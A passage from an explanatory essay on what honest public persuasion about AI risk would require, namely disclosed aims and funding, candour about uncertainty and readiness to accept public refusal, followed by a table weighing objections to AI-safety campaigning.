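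Honest persuasion would need at least three things. First, campaigners would have to disclose their aims and their funding. A group that asks for a pause should say whether it hopes the pause will end in a superintelligence, because a supporter might object to that. It should also name its funders. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* explains that the non-profit Public First doesn't have to name its donors, although Anthropic has announced that it gave the group $20 million. Voters can reasonably want to know that a company building advanced AI helps fund a campaign about how to regulate it.

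Campaigners would also have to be open about uncertainty. Big Technology describes estimates such as a 10% chance of extinction as guesswork that only looks mathematical. Campaigners can still use such an estimate if they say that it is one person's judgement and that other experts put the risk close to zero. The "dark arts" that some Friendly AI advocates considered in 2009 would fail this requirement, because such methods work by keeping people from weighing the evidence.

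The hardest requirement is being ready to accept the public's refusal. Campaigners could make their readiness believable by saying in advance what would count as a refusal, such as a referendum or a law passed after a full public debate, and by promising not to support any project that ignores it. The Future of Life Institute's statement comes close to this, since it makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for ending the prohibition it calls for. Supporters of a safety programme could adopt the same condition and would give up only the ability to proceed against the public's wishes.

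### Which objections apply to every campaign?

Only the elite-first objection, if it is right, counts against public campaigning as a whole, and it implies that campaigning is wasted effort rather than harmful. The strength of the other objections depends largely on a campaign's message, timing and demands.

| Objection | What it counts against most | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Messages about AI's power, especially before governments had noticed it | Explaining the danger to the builder and seeking agreement between rivals |
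| False alarm | Confident predictions with a date | Modest estimates and warnings that people can check |
| One party's cause | Messages and messengers that only one side trusts | Sponsors from both parties |
| Lost content | Any mass campaign to some extent, but mainly one for a complicated programme | An argument that stays true when shortened |
| Elite-first | All public campaigning, particularly for research money | Evidence that voters can move officials whom experts can't |
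| Legitimacy | Any campaign that has already settled the answer | Disclosed aims and a promise to accept a refusal |

The elite-first and legitimacy objections conflict. Private meetings with ministers and scientists may produce a research programme sooner than a public campaign would, but they give voters even less say in whether anyone should build a superintelligence. An advocate who avoids the public because they consider persuasion manipulative, and then quietly asks a president to fund the project, makes the legitimacy problem worse.
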